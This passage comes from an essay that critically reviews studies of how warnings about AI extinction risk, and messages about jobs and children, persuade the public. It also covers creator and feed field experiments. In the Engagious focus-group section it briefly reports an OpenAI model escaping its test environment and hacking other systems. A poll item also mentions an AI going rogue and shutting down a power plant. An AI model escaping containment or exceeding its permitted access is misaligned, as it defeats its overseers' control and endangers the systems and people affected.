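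Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. On average 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the video or article. The mean estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did slightly better than articles, by 4.8 points.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Awareness rose among 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist, 48% of those who saw one from CNN or CNBC, and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. An essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, also raised awareness among 48% and produced the largest rise in the average probability estimate, 11 points. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

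The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* reports that support for the six-month pause demanded in the open letter also rose, from 24% to 39%. Support for the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, rose from 22% to 35%. The exception was again Fox News, where the share who said yes fell.

These are big changes for a few minutes of reading or viewing. Some of the increase is probably real, but it is hard to say how much, because participants had to estimate the chance of extinction from AI before they saw the item. Someone who had never connected the two would have done so by the second round of questions, even if the video had been about an unrelated subject. The questions about a pause have a similar weakness, because the items from CNN and CNBC argued for a pause, so participants had just heard the expected answer.

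Even in the most successful groups, about half of the participants either left AI off their list or ranked it no higher than before, shortly after seeing an item about AI destroying humanity. A few of them had already ranked it first, but most had not.

The comparisons between items are weaker still. With 50 people per item, chance can push a result of 50% up or down by about 14 points, so the gap between The Economist and CNN could be due to chance. The gap with Fox News is larger, and the observatory suggests that people responded less to its video because they trusted the channel less. But the Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN's featured a computer scientist explaining why experiments must stop. Researchers would have to show the same video under different logos to test the effect of trust, and present the same script as an article and as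 a video to test the effect of format.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) gives some idea of how much people's estimates change when they have been given no good reason to change them. About 500 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, presented as an explanation of why AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

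20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3% on average. The dummy argument did better than two of the real ones at raising estimates, and people found it more compelling than most of them. With fewer than 50 people per argument, that ranking is mostly noise, and AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy". Counting only the people who raised their estimate would still be misleading, because it would leave out the 15% who lowered it and make the arguments look far more persuasive.

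The participants also responded strongly to objections. In a first round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate of the risk as raised it. Without the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. Online warnings usually appear near replies and rival videos, so a warning may persuade more people when tested alone than it would in a comment section.

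### The Harvard event

The March 2026 event at Harvard gave people far more than a short text. Nate Soares, co-author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

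The 20-point rise in the median estimate makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Participants ticked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. The mean rose by 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people ticked the same range both times.

The change in estimates differed widely between groups. The mean estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge, and by 3 among those who knew a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, but that fall came from just two people.

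Newcomers plausibly do change their views more. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern using proper control groups. Their science-funding exercise raised policy support among people unfamiliar with the issue and had almost no effect on the rest. But the Harvard organizers asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views the talk had shaken might well decide they hadn't known much before, and people who disagreed with it might feel more like experts. Either reaction would create some of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

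Self-selection could bias the result in either direction. People who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are probably more open to the argument than the average voter, but their estimates also had less room to rise. Their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards.

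The lack of a control group and the loss of respondents are more serious problems. About 180 people attended the talk, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 could be matched across both. Forty people answered before the talk but not after it. If some of them left because the talk didn't impress them, the remaining respondents would make the audience look more persuaded than it was.

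The organizers could have asked a random half of the audience before the event and the other half after it, so that nobody answered twice. This would have reduced the pressure to give a consistent or expected second answer. With only 180 people, however, a change of 6 points would have been hard to detect this way.

Comparing separate groups at different times doesn't solve the problem unless researchers assign people to the groups at random. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate focus groups that reacted to messages in July and August. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and it didn't persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. The August script described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems.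 Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

The incident may well explain the better result, especially as most participants hadn't heard of it before. But the August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a weak argument about AI making people dumber had been replaced with one about dehumanization. The news had also changed between the two rounds. If Engagious had given both scripts to randomly chosen groups in August, it could have ruled out the news and any difference between the participants as explanations, but not the other changes to the script.

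### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* used a simpler method and reported a far more striking result. Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. After an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable".

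Wilson's question can't support that conclusion. The possible answers were less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Because three of the five count as "more concerned", 60% of people ticking boxes at random would be expected to fall into that group. Wilson also scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random ticking would give an average of 1.0. The actual average was 1.5.

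Even with a balanced set of answers, people would still have the deeper problem of reporting a change they may not be able to observe. Suppose a man was fairly worried about AI this morning and is exactly as worried after reading Wilson's text. He might choose "slightly more concerned" to show that he is concerned, because "no change" could sound as if he thought the text was unconvincing or the danger unimportant. He also has no record of what he would have answered this morning, and the question implies that the reading might have affected him.

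Only 2% of Wilson's participants said they had become less concerned. AI Impacts instead asked people for a numerical estimate before and after reading, and 15% gave a lower number the second time. The texts and samples were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that people rarely say they are less worried even when their own estimates go down.

Wilson assigned the four texts at random, which should make comparisons between them fair. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Without a group that read something else, he could not estimate how much any of the texts changed opinion.

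### How long the effect lasts

All these studies questioned people straight after the message, and no published randomized test of an extinction warning seems to have questioned participants again weeks later. Research on other messages is only a rough guide to how long the effects last. Around 40% of the effect of persuasive chatbot conversations remained after a month. If belief in existential harm faded at the same rate, a rise of 0.25 points would shrink to about 0.1. The effects of headlines might fade faster, since people engage with them less than with a conversation. But Velez and colleagues point out that single-exposure experiments can miss the effect of repetition, and a campaign can show its message many times.

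Cost is a poor reason not to run a follow-up survey. Wilson paid $125.71 for his 80 recruited participants. At that rate, Hoes and Gilardi could have questioned all 4,800 people from their June experiment again for about $7,500.

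## Tests that compare warnings of extinction with other messages

A campaigner with a fixed budget may have to choose between a video about extinction and one about jobs or children. An experiment that tests a single warning can't show which would be more effective. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations compared such messages. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last.

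### How people ranked 18 messages

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, in which people choose between messages instead of rating them. Suppose a woman sees four messages, about lost jobs, harm to children, inequality and extinction. She picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. From those two choices, the researchers learn five of the six comparisons between pairs of messages. She finds the message about jobs more compelling than the other three, and those about children and inequality more compelling than the one about extinction. The researchers don't learn how she ranks children against inequality. She then chooses again from another four messages.

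The simplest way to turn these choices into a score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If a message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as most compelling 400 times and as least compelling 100 times, it scores +0.3. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

Each participant made 15 such choices, each from four randomly drawn messages. Every message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance has little influence on the scores. Forced choices also stop people from giving everything the highest rating, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants nearly did when they rated the impact of different harms.

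| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | Ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | Ages 35–44 |
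| Existential risk | Last | Ages 18–24, where it came fourth of six |

The scores only compare the messages with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Someone who would sign any petition against AI companies could give the same answers as someone who would sign none.

There was also no control group, and nobody measured opinions before and after. People may find a message compelling when they already agree with it, in which case showing it to them doesn't change their opinion. Around seven in ten Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. An extinction message could rank last and still change more minds than one about jobs, because fewer people already agree with it. How compelling people find a message is also a doubtful guide to whether it persuades them. In the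 AI Impacts survey, people found a dummy argument about music production more compelling than most of the real arguments about extinction.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only choices between messages. Their focus groups gave some reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

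Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages quoted somebody whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. With a different third message, mental health might have ranked in the middle. The choice of messages may have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what a campaign could say.

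Their summary says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* overstates the finding further by saying that extinction is last on the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic, though the test didn't ask people what concerned them. The exception for young adults could matter to campaigns that sponsor creators, although a sample of this size would include only about 130 people of that age.

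### Whether people avoid thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death, so a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch their attention and then make them defensive.

This argument comes from terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to their view of the world. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about their own death, and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a task meant to distract them, they all rate an essay that praises or criticizes their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should favor the patriotic essay more strongly.

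Hundreds of published studies reported effects of this kind, but large replications have mostly failed to find them. For the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, researchers in 21 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with 2,220 people. The effect was 0.07 SD, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17, so it could easily be zero. They write that the field now needs a convincing demonstration of the basic effect. Treger and colleagues report further failures, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

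The older successes may partly reflect which studies got published. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (2022), Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 SD, but when they corrected for the tendency to publish successes and drop failures, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15 SD.

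Defenders of the theory argue that flaws in the 21-laboratory project's methods made it likely to miss a real effect, according to *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis that varied the statistical assumptions and which studies and participants to include. Most versions gave evidence against the effect.

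*Registered Replication Report*, a project by 22 laboratories with 3,447 people, supported one part of the theory by finding that a reminder of death makes people think about death, most strongly straight afterwards. But it doesn't follow that they then reject what they have been told.

The evidence on AI itself gives the theory little support. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people more likely to believe in existential harm, whereas a defensive reaction should have made them less likely to. The search data that Trippenbach and colleagues use elsewhere also fit poorly with the death-avoidance argument. Stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots are reminders of death too, yet they drew far more searches than anything about extinction. It is still possible that people scroll past a video about extinction, which paid survey participants can't do as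 easily.

### Exponential growth and personal experience

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, a finding with strong support in psychology. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every four months, it will be eight times as high after a year and 512 times as high after three. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected equal steps after that would predict only a tenfold rise in three years. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.

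That is plausible, but it can't explain why messages about jobs worked better than messages about extinction. Forecasts of mass unemployment usually assume the same rapid progress, so the bias should weaken both messages.

The third reason, a lack of personal reference, fits the results better. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing a personal story made distant risks feel closer, which also supports this explanation. Campaigners could therefore try to make extinction feel personal instead of dropping the subject.

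Personal experience doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. The theme of AI helping to make weapons of mass destruction beat inequality and mental health, even though hardly any Americans have personal experience of such weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its score to worries about global security at the time. Perhaps a message needs to describe a danger that people already consider real, even if they haven't experienced it themselves.

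The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed all three explanations from research on other subjects. They had no experiment showing that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

A more direct approach is to ask people why they reject the warning. Rethink Priorities showed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement to 1,101 Americans on Prolific and asked them whether they agreed and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

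| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | 1% |

The most common objection is partly to the sentence's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that AI doesn't belong with them, a view someone could hold and still support strict safety laws. Among participants younger than the median age of 30, 43% of objectors raised other priorities, often climate change, compared with 28% of older objectors. A campaign aimed at young viewers might do better to leave the comparison out.

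Only about ten of the 342 objectors mentioned science fiction, though campaigners often worry about sounding like it. The association didn't seem to hurt in the Engagious focus groups either. When participants heard in August about the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, they brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves, and many were horrified.

That incident is also relevant to two of the other objections. Some of the people who trusted in human control told Rethink Priorities that an AI can't do anything without a human's instructions. A news story can contradict that belief, but not the judgment that climate change matters more. The "not yet" objection has probably also become somewhat less persuasive since 2023.

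None of the headings was about fear of death. The death-avoidance argument could still be right, because people may not know why they reject an idea. Rethink Priorities warns that some of the stated reasons may be rationalizations. If so, answering these people's objections might not change their minds.

### The case for naming extinction

The best-known opponents of softer messages work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy group that aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that only the "full unvarnished message" will motivate action on that scale. It adds that many people at other organizations privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public.

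Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for talking about it openly. People notice when an advocate argues about issues he privately considers secondary. Politicians are more receptive to concerns about extinction than advocates assume. Measures against deepfakes or even AI-assisted terrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to persuade the public gradually, starting with familiar harms and moving to unfamiliar ones.

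Soares offers little evidence of how people react. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which advocates cautiously raised the possibility of AI helping Iran with nuclear material, and an elected official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. It also reports how people responded when asked to endorse Soares's book. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. All of these reactions came from elites, so they are little evidence of how a stranger would react to a video.

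Soares had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares concluded that it was too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He admits that he can't settle which of them was right, and notes that each read the same events as support for their own existing view.

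His argument about policy is stronger, and some polling supports it. When Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked Americans how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI, 54% chose new jobs and 17% chose direct payments. Both policies would help workers without slowing AI down.

The same firm combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos. The most effective topic was economic populism about AI, including a script that promised displaced workers a new job, health care and secure housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Unlike the Seismic ranking, these experiments measured changes in opinion. However, they measured support for Democrats, which a video can increase without making anyone favor limits on AI.

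Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that public support for action on everyday harms might not extend to catastrophic risks. They hope for "spillover", in which a scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. They concede that the result might instead be age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without putting any of those measures in place.

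So the dispute is partly about which laws would be enough. An advocate who thinks testing and audits would prevent disaster can reasonably start with children. MIRI thinks they wouldn't, so in its view that approach would lead to inadequate laws even if it succeeded. There is some middle ground, since a halt to more powerful systems would also protect jobs, and a person could want one without fearing extinction. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomes anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, whatever their reasons. It objects only to tying that demand to positions on AI art or military drones, which would drive some supporters away.

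Other campaigners who fear extinction disagree about tactics. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning parents' worries and local fights over data centers. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement built on those worries would drop extinction from its demands. Transformer also reports that a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most.

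In Jain's poll, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue. If believing in the danger doesn't make people prioritize it, a campaign that only spreads the belief may not achieve much. Sherman thinks campaigns also need to convince people that they can make a difference.

### Whether concern about one harm carries over to another

People who worry about one use of AI tend to worry about others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans about eight concerns, including an AI recommending cancer treatment, the loss of their own job and scam calls. The answers had an alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, of 0.87. That implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two concerns, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But a general liking or dislike of AI could explain this pattern,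 so it doesn't show that making someone more worried about jobs would make them more worried about anything else.

Support for penalties is also similar across very different harms. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favors regulating AI. 70% would impose major fines or penalties on a company if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist. Only 43% would punish a company whose AI answered a student's homework questions wrongly.

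Voters therefore seem willing to hold companies responsible for a rogue system without first hearing a story about children. But a power cut is much less serious than extinction, and nobody could enforce a fine if everyone had died.

In one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction also increased belief in immediate harms. Campaigners who lead with jobs need the opposite effect, in which concern about jobs increases belief in the risk of extinction. The Engagious focus groups are the closest test of this. Both rounds began with current problems and built up to catastrophe, but conservatives were unconvinced in July, before the script included a real incident, so their concern about current problems didn't carry over by itself.

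Yet participants in the first round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August list included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

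These were small groups reacting to scripts written to persuade them, and the policies were much milder than a worldwide shutdown. Most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not restrain China supported a binding international agreement. That was the closest the groups came to MIRI's position.

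## Field experiments on creators and feeds followed for weeks or months

Someone who follows a creator may watch dozens of their videos over several months, so single-message experiments could miss much of a creator's influence. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested prolonged exposure during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and surveyed them first in August 2024, then shortly before the November election, and finally in January 2025.

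This experiment and the large experiments on the feeds of X, Facebook and YouTube all measured how weeks or months of social media affect political opinions. None of them dealt with AI or any other risk from technology, so campaigners who warn about extinction can learn from them only by analogy.

### Five creators for four and a half months

Chmel and colleagues randomly chose which kind of creator each participant got, and a program picked five of that kind to match the person's interests. One group got creators whose videos were mostly political and commented on the news from the left. Another got creators whose videos were mostly apolitical, on subjects like food, fashion or celebrities. These creators held a fellowship from the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on climate change, democracy, the economy and public health. A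 third group got non-political creators, such as comedians and people who film animals.

Two more groups followed nobody for the study. Every two weeks, one received texts and emails that summarized the initiative's topics. The other, the control group, received nothing.

Few people would watch five unfamiliar creators for months just because a researcher suggested it, so some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by passing each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes wouldn't teach anything relevant. These participants won 63% of the prizes, an average of about $113 per person.

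The payments got people to watch the videos. Participants in the quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 videos by each creator, or roughly 60 in total. The YouTube histories that some of them shared broadly confirm this, but also show 9.5 times as much viewing of these creators in weeks when a quiz was open as in other weeks. Among participants who got only the recommendations, or a dollar for each creator they followed, viewing increased about 30% as much as in the quiz groups, and recall of the videos improved only about 15% as much.

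Chmel and colleagues based their main results on the quiz groups. Each began with about 360 people, compared with about 725 in the control group, so the margins of error are wide.

### What changed, and compared with whom

The table shows how far the followers of left-leaning creators differed from the control group and from the followers of non-political creators. A plus sign means more liberal, except in the last row, where it means more active. A dagger marks results that were statistically significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of outcomes.

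| Outcome | Mostly apolitical vs control | Mostly political vs control | Mostly apolitical vs non-political | Mostly political vs non-political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy positions, October | +0.05 SD | +0.03 SD | +0.15 SD† | +0.12 SD† |
| Policy positions, January | +0.03 SD | +0.05 SD | −0.01 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Chose to donate to a liberal cause, January | +13 points† | +8 points† | +7 points† | +3 points |
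| Said they had voted for Kamala Harris | −2 points | +3 points | +2 points | +6 points† |
| Political participation, October | −0.04 SD | −0.04 SD | −0.03 SD | −0.03 SD |

The headline effect on policy positions was a little over 0.1 SD, equivalent to a shift of about 5 or 6 percentage points from an even split. This effect is relative to people who followed non-political creators, and most of it arose because those people moved to the right. Compared with the control group, the effect was at most 0.05 SD and could easily be zero.

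If a campaign's videos replace the same amount of time spent watching something harmless, the right benchmark is the non-political group, but if the campaign gets people to spend more time online, the right benchmark is the control group.

By January the gap in policy positions had vanished, and followers of mostly political creators had lost most of their extra warmth towards the Democrats. But both groups with left-leaning creators still rated the Republican Party about 4 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the non-political group did. Followers of mostly political creators also still knew more about current politics. In October they scored 19 percentage points higher than the control group, which got 43% of questions right, and in January they were still 14 points ahead.

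The most striking result in January came from a donation task, in which participants divided $100 among up to two of ten charities. The researchers paid out the donations of 50 participants chosen at random. In the control group, 61% chose a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of mostly political ones, which Chmel and colleagues summarize as an effect of about 10 points.

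About half of that may have had nothing to do with the creators' politics, because the share was also about 6 points higher among people who had spent the autumn watching comedians and animals. Months of paid quizzes may have made them more willing to take part in whatever the researchers asked next. Compared with this group, which had taken the same kind of quizzes, the increases were 7 and 3 points, and the smaller one could be due to chance.

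After correcting for 94 comparisons, Chmel and colleagues still had solid evidence for the effects on knowledge and donations. For changes in policy and party attitudes, the estimated risk of a false positive was as high as 30%. The evidence for attitude change looks stronger when all the political positions are combined into one measure. On that measure, followers of mostly political creators were 0.08 SD more liberal than the control group in October and 0.10 SD more liberal in January.

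The texts and emails did surprisingly well, so it is unclear how much videos would add for a campaigner who already has a mailing list. In October, people who had received the texts and emails were about as liberal on this combined measure as followers of mostly apolitical creators, and the 0.05 SD gap between them and followers of mostly political creators could be due to chance. Some evidence of an advantage for the mostly political creators appeared only in January.

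Some of the researchers manage the initiative that supplied many of the creators, which gives them an interest in a good result. Those researchers had no access to the data, and the team had registered a detailed plan in advance. Demand effects are a greater worry than in most online surveys, because 73% of participants guessed that the study was partly about creators' effect on political attitudes. But participants didn't report being more politically active, as people trying to please the researchers probably also would have.

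### Why the non-political group moved right

Chmel and colleagues' explanation is that the quizzes increased the total time people spent on social media. By January, followers of non-political creators reported spending about 13% more hours a week on the three platforms than the control group. The participants leaned left, with 46% closer to the Democrats and 26% closer to the Republicans, but the videos in their YouTube histories were politically balanced on average. Spending more time online would therefore have exposed them to more material to the right of their own views. Conservative videos may also have been more persuasive than liberal ones that autumn.

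The political slant of the group's other YouTube viewing did not detectably change. This counts against the idea that a comedian's channel led people to right-wing channels.

However, this explanation relies on a small increase in viewing. The typical control participant who shared a YouTube history watched 930 videos during the study, and about 7% of videos in these histories were political. A 13% increase would add about nine political videos, only some of them conservative. That seems too few to move participants by nearly 0.1 SD, unless Instagram and TikTok were far more political than YouTube.

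Chance may therefore partly explain the group's shift to the right on policy, which was only marginally significant and had disappeared by January. Chance is a less likely explanation for the October shift of 0.07 SD on the combined measure of political positions. If chance exaggerated the policy shift, the comparison with non-political creators also exaggerates how much the left-leaning creators persuaded people. The true effect on policy positions would then be somewhere between the 0.03 SD and the 0.15 SD in the table.

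### Trust and the number of political videos

Mostly apolitical and mostly political creators had similar effects on policy positions, even though about 20% of the first group's videos were political, compared with 77% of the second group's. Assuming viewers watched the same number of videos from either group, the effect per political video was about four times as large for the mostly apolitical creators.

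Chmel and colleagues think trust explains this. Viewers can come to feel that they know a creator who has never heard of them, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. Suppose a woman has watched a baker's videos for two months, and one day he explains why prescription drugs cost so much. She likes him, he has never tried to win her vote, and she may not think of the video as political. She has more reason to be wary of a commentator who attacks Republicans every day.

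The survey answers fit this account. On a five-point scale, participants rated mostly apolitical creators about a quarter of a point more trustworthy than mostly political ones. They didn't notice any increase in political content in their feeds. Participants who trusted their creators more, and felt closer to them, changed their views more.

Creators who posted mostly about politics seem to have relied on volume instead. Their followers became 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would turn to creators first for political information. These creators also had clearer effects on people's views of the parties, perhaps because they said openly which party they favored.

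The comparison per video is weaker evidence for trust than it looks, because later political videos may have less effect than earlier ones. If most of the effect comes from the first dozen, creators who make only a dozen will have a larger average effect per video, however much viewers trust them. To tell whether trust or the number of videos explains the difference, researchers would have to vary the number of political videos from the same creators.

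It is also unclear whether repeated viewing built the trust. Nobody rated the creators in August, and the average ratings for trust and connection barely changed between October and January. Viewers may have formed their opinions of the creators within weeks, or even after the first video. Persuasion could also have produced some of the trust, since people tend to trust someone who has just said something they agree with.

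Creators can also lose their audience's goodwill. Chmel and colleagues cite research finding that loyal followers disengaged from Instagram influencers who suddenly became political during the Israel–Hamas conflict. The mostly apolitical creators in the experiment were more careful, choosing their own topics and presenting them in their usual style. Someone who normally reviews lipstick might keep her viewers' trust if she occasionally made a video about AI, but probably not if she suddenly devoted her channel to extinction.

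### Opinions moved, but people did not act

None of the creators detectably changed how many people registered, voted, attended protests or took part in politics in other ways. For some participants, Chmel and colleagues checked self-reported registration and turnout against official voter records. They could rule out an increase of more than 0.1 standard deviations in overall participation.

The initiative's videos included appeals to register and vote, but they had little room to increase either, partly because the 2024 election had one of the highest turnouts in decades and 85% of participants were already registered in August. That doesn't explain the lack of an effect on protests and other activities, which far fewer people take part in.

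Another possibility is that people changed their views without becoming more hopeful about political change. The creators had no detectable effect on whether participants thought that they, or people acting together, could bring it about. Many of the left-leaning creators were disappointed with the Democratic Party that year. Viewers may see little reason to go to a meeting about corporate power if the person who convinced them it was a problem doubts that politics can fix it.

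The donations are not much of an exception, because participants were dividing the researchers' money and their choice had only a small chance of being carried out. Someone willing to give an environmental group $100 of that money might never give it $5 of their own.

Even the effect on votes is doubtful. Followers of mostly political creators were 6 points more likely than the non-political group to say they had voted for Harris. But they were about 8 points less likely to say they had voted for a Democrat for the Senate, which is hard to reconcile with successful persuasion.

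Other online experiences may do more to get people to vote. Chmel and colleagues cite an experiment in which restoring Instagram's political recommendations slightly raised turnout, especially among younger users who leaned towards Trump. Still, a campaign that needs voters to call their representatives can't assume that the viewers it persuades will do so unprompted.

The creators also didn't detectably change which issues people considered most important. An AI campaign with the same effects would leave AI risk about as low among voters' priorities as before.

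### Switching X's algorithm on and off

People also see political messages from accounts they never chose to follow, because platforms decide what to show them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and put the posts it predicted would be engaging near the top.

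The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore separately test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' opinions more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, close to what Chmel and colleagues found when they compared left-leaning creators with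 non-political ones.

Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse any of this. The average effect was 0.02 SD, easily consistent with zero. Party identity and hostility towards the other party didn't detectably change in either direction, so people had shifted their views on particular subjects without coming to see themselves as more Republican.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% against 15%) and far fewer posts from news organizations (11% against 27%). New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts of conservative political activists, which would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm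 on than in those of people who hadn't.

Another explanation is that the two groups of users differed from the start. Those on the chronological feed had changed X's default setting, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these traits didn't alter the results. But people who like to control what they see may also respond differently to an algorithm, and the researchers had no measure of that preference.

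If the first explanation is right, a follow is worth much more to a campaign than a view, because followers get a channel's later videos without further effort, while someone who scrolls past an advert has to come across the campaign again. Similarly, Chmel and colleagues found that participants in the quiz groups still watched several videos a week by their assigned creators on YouTube in the month after the last quiz, although they were no longer being paid.

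### Why Facebook and YouTube showed little

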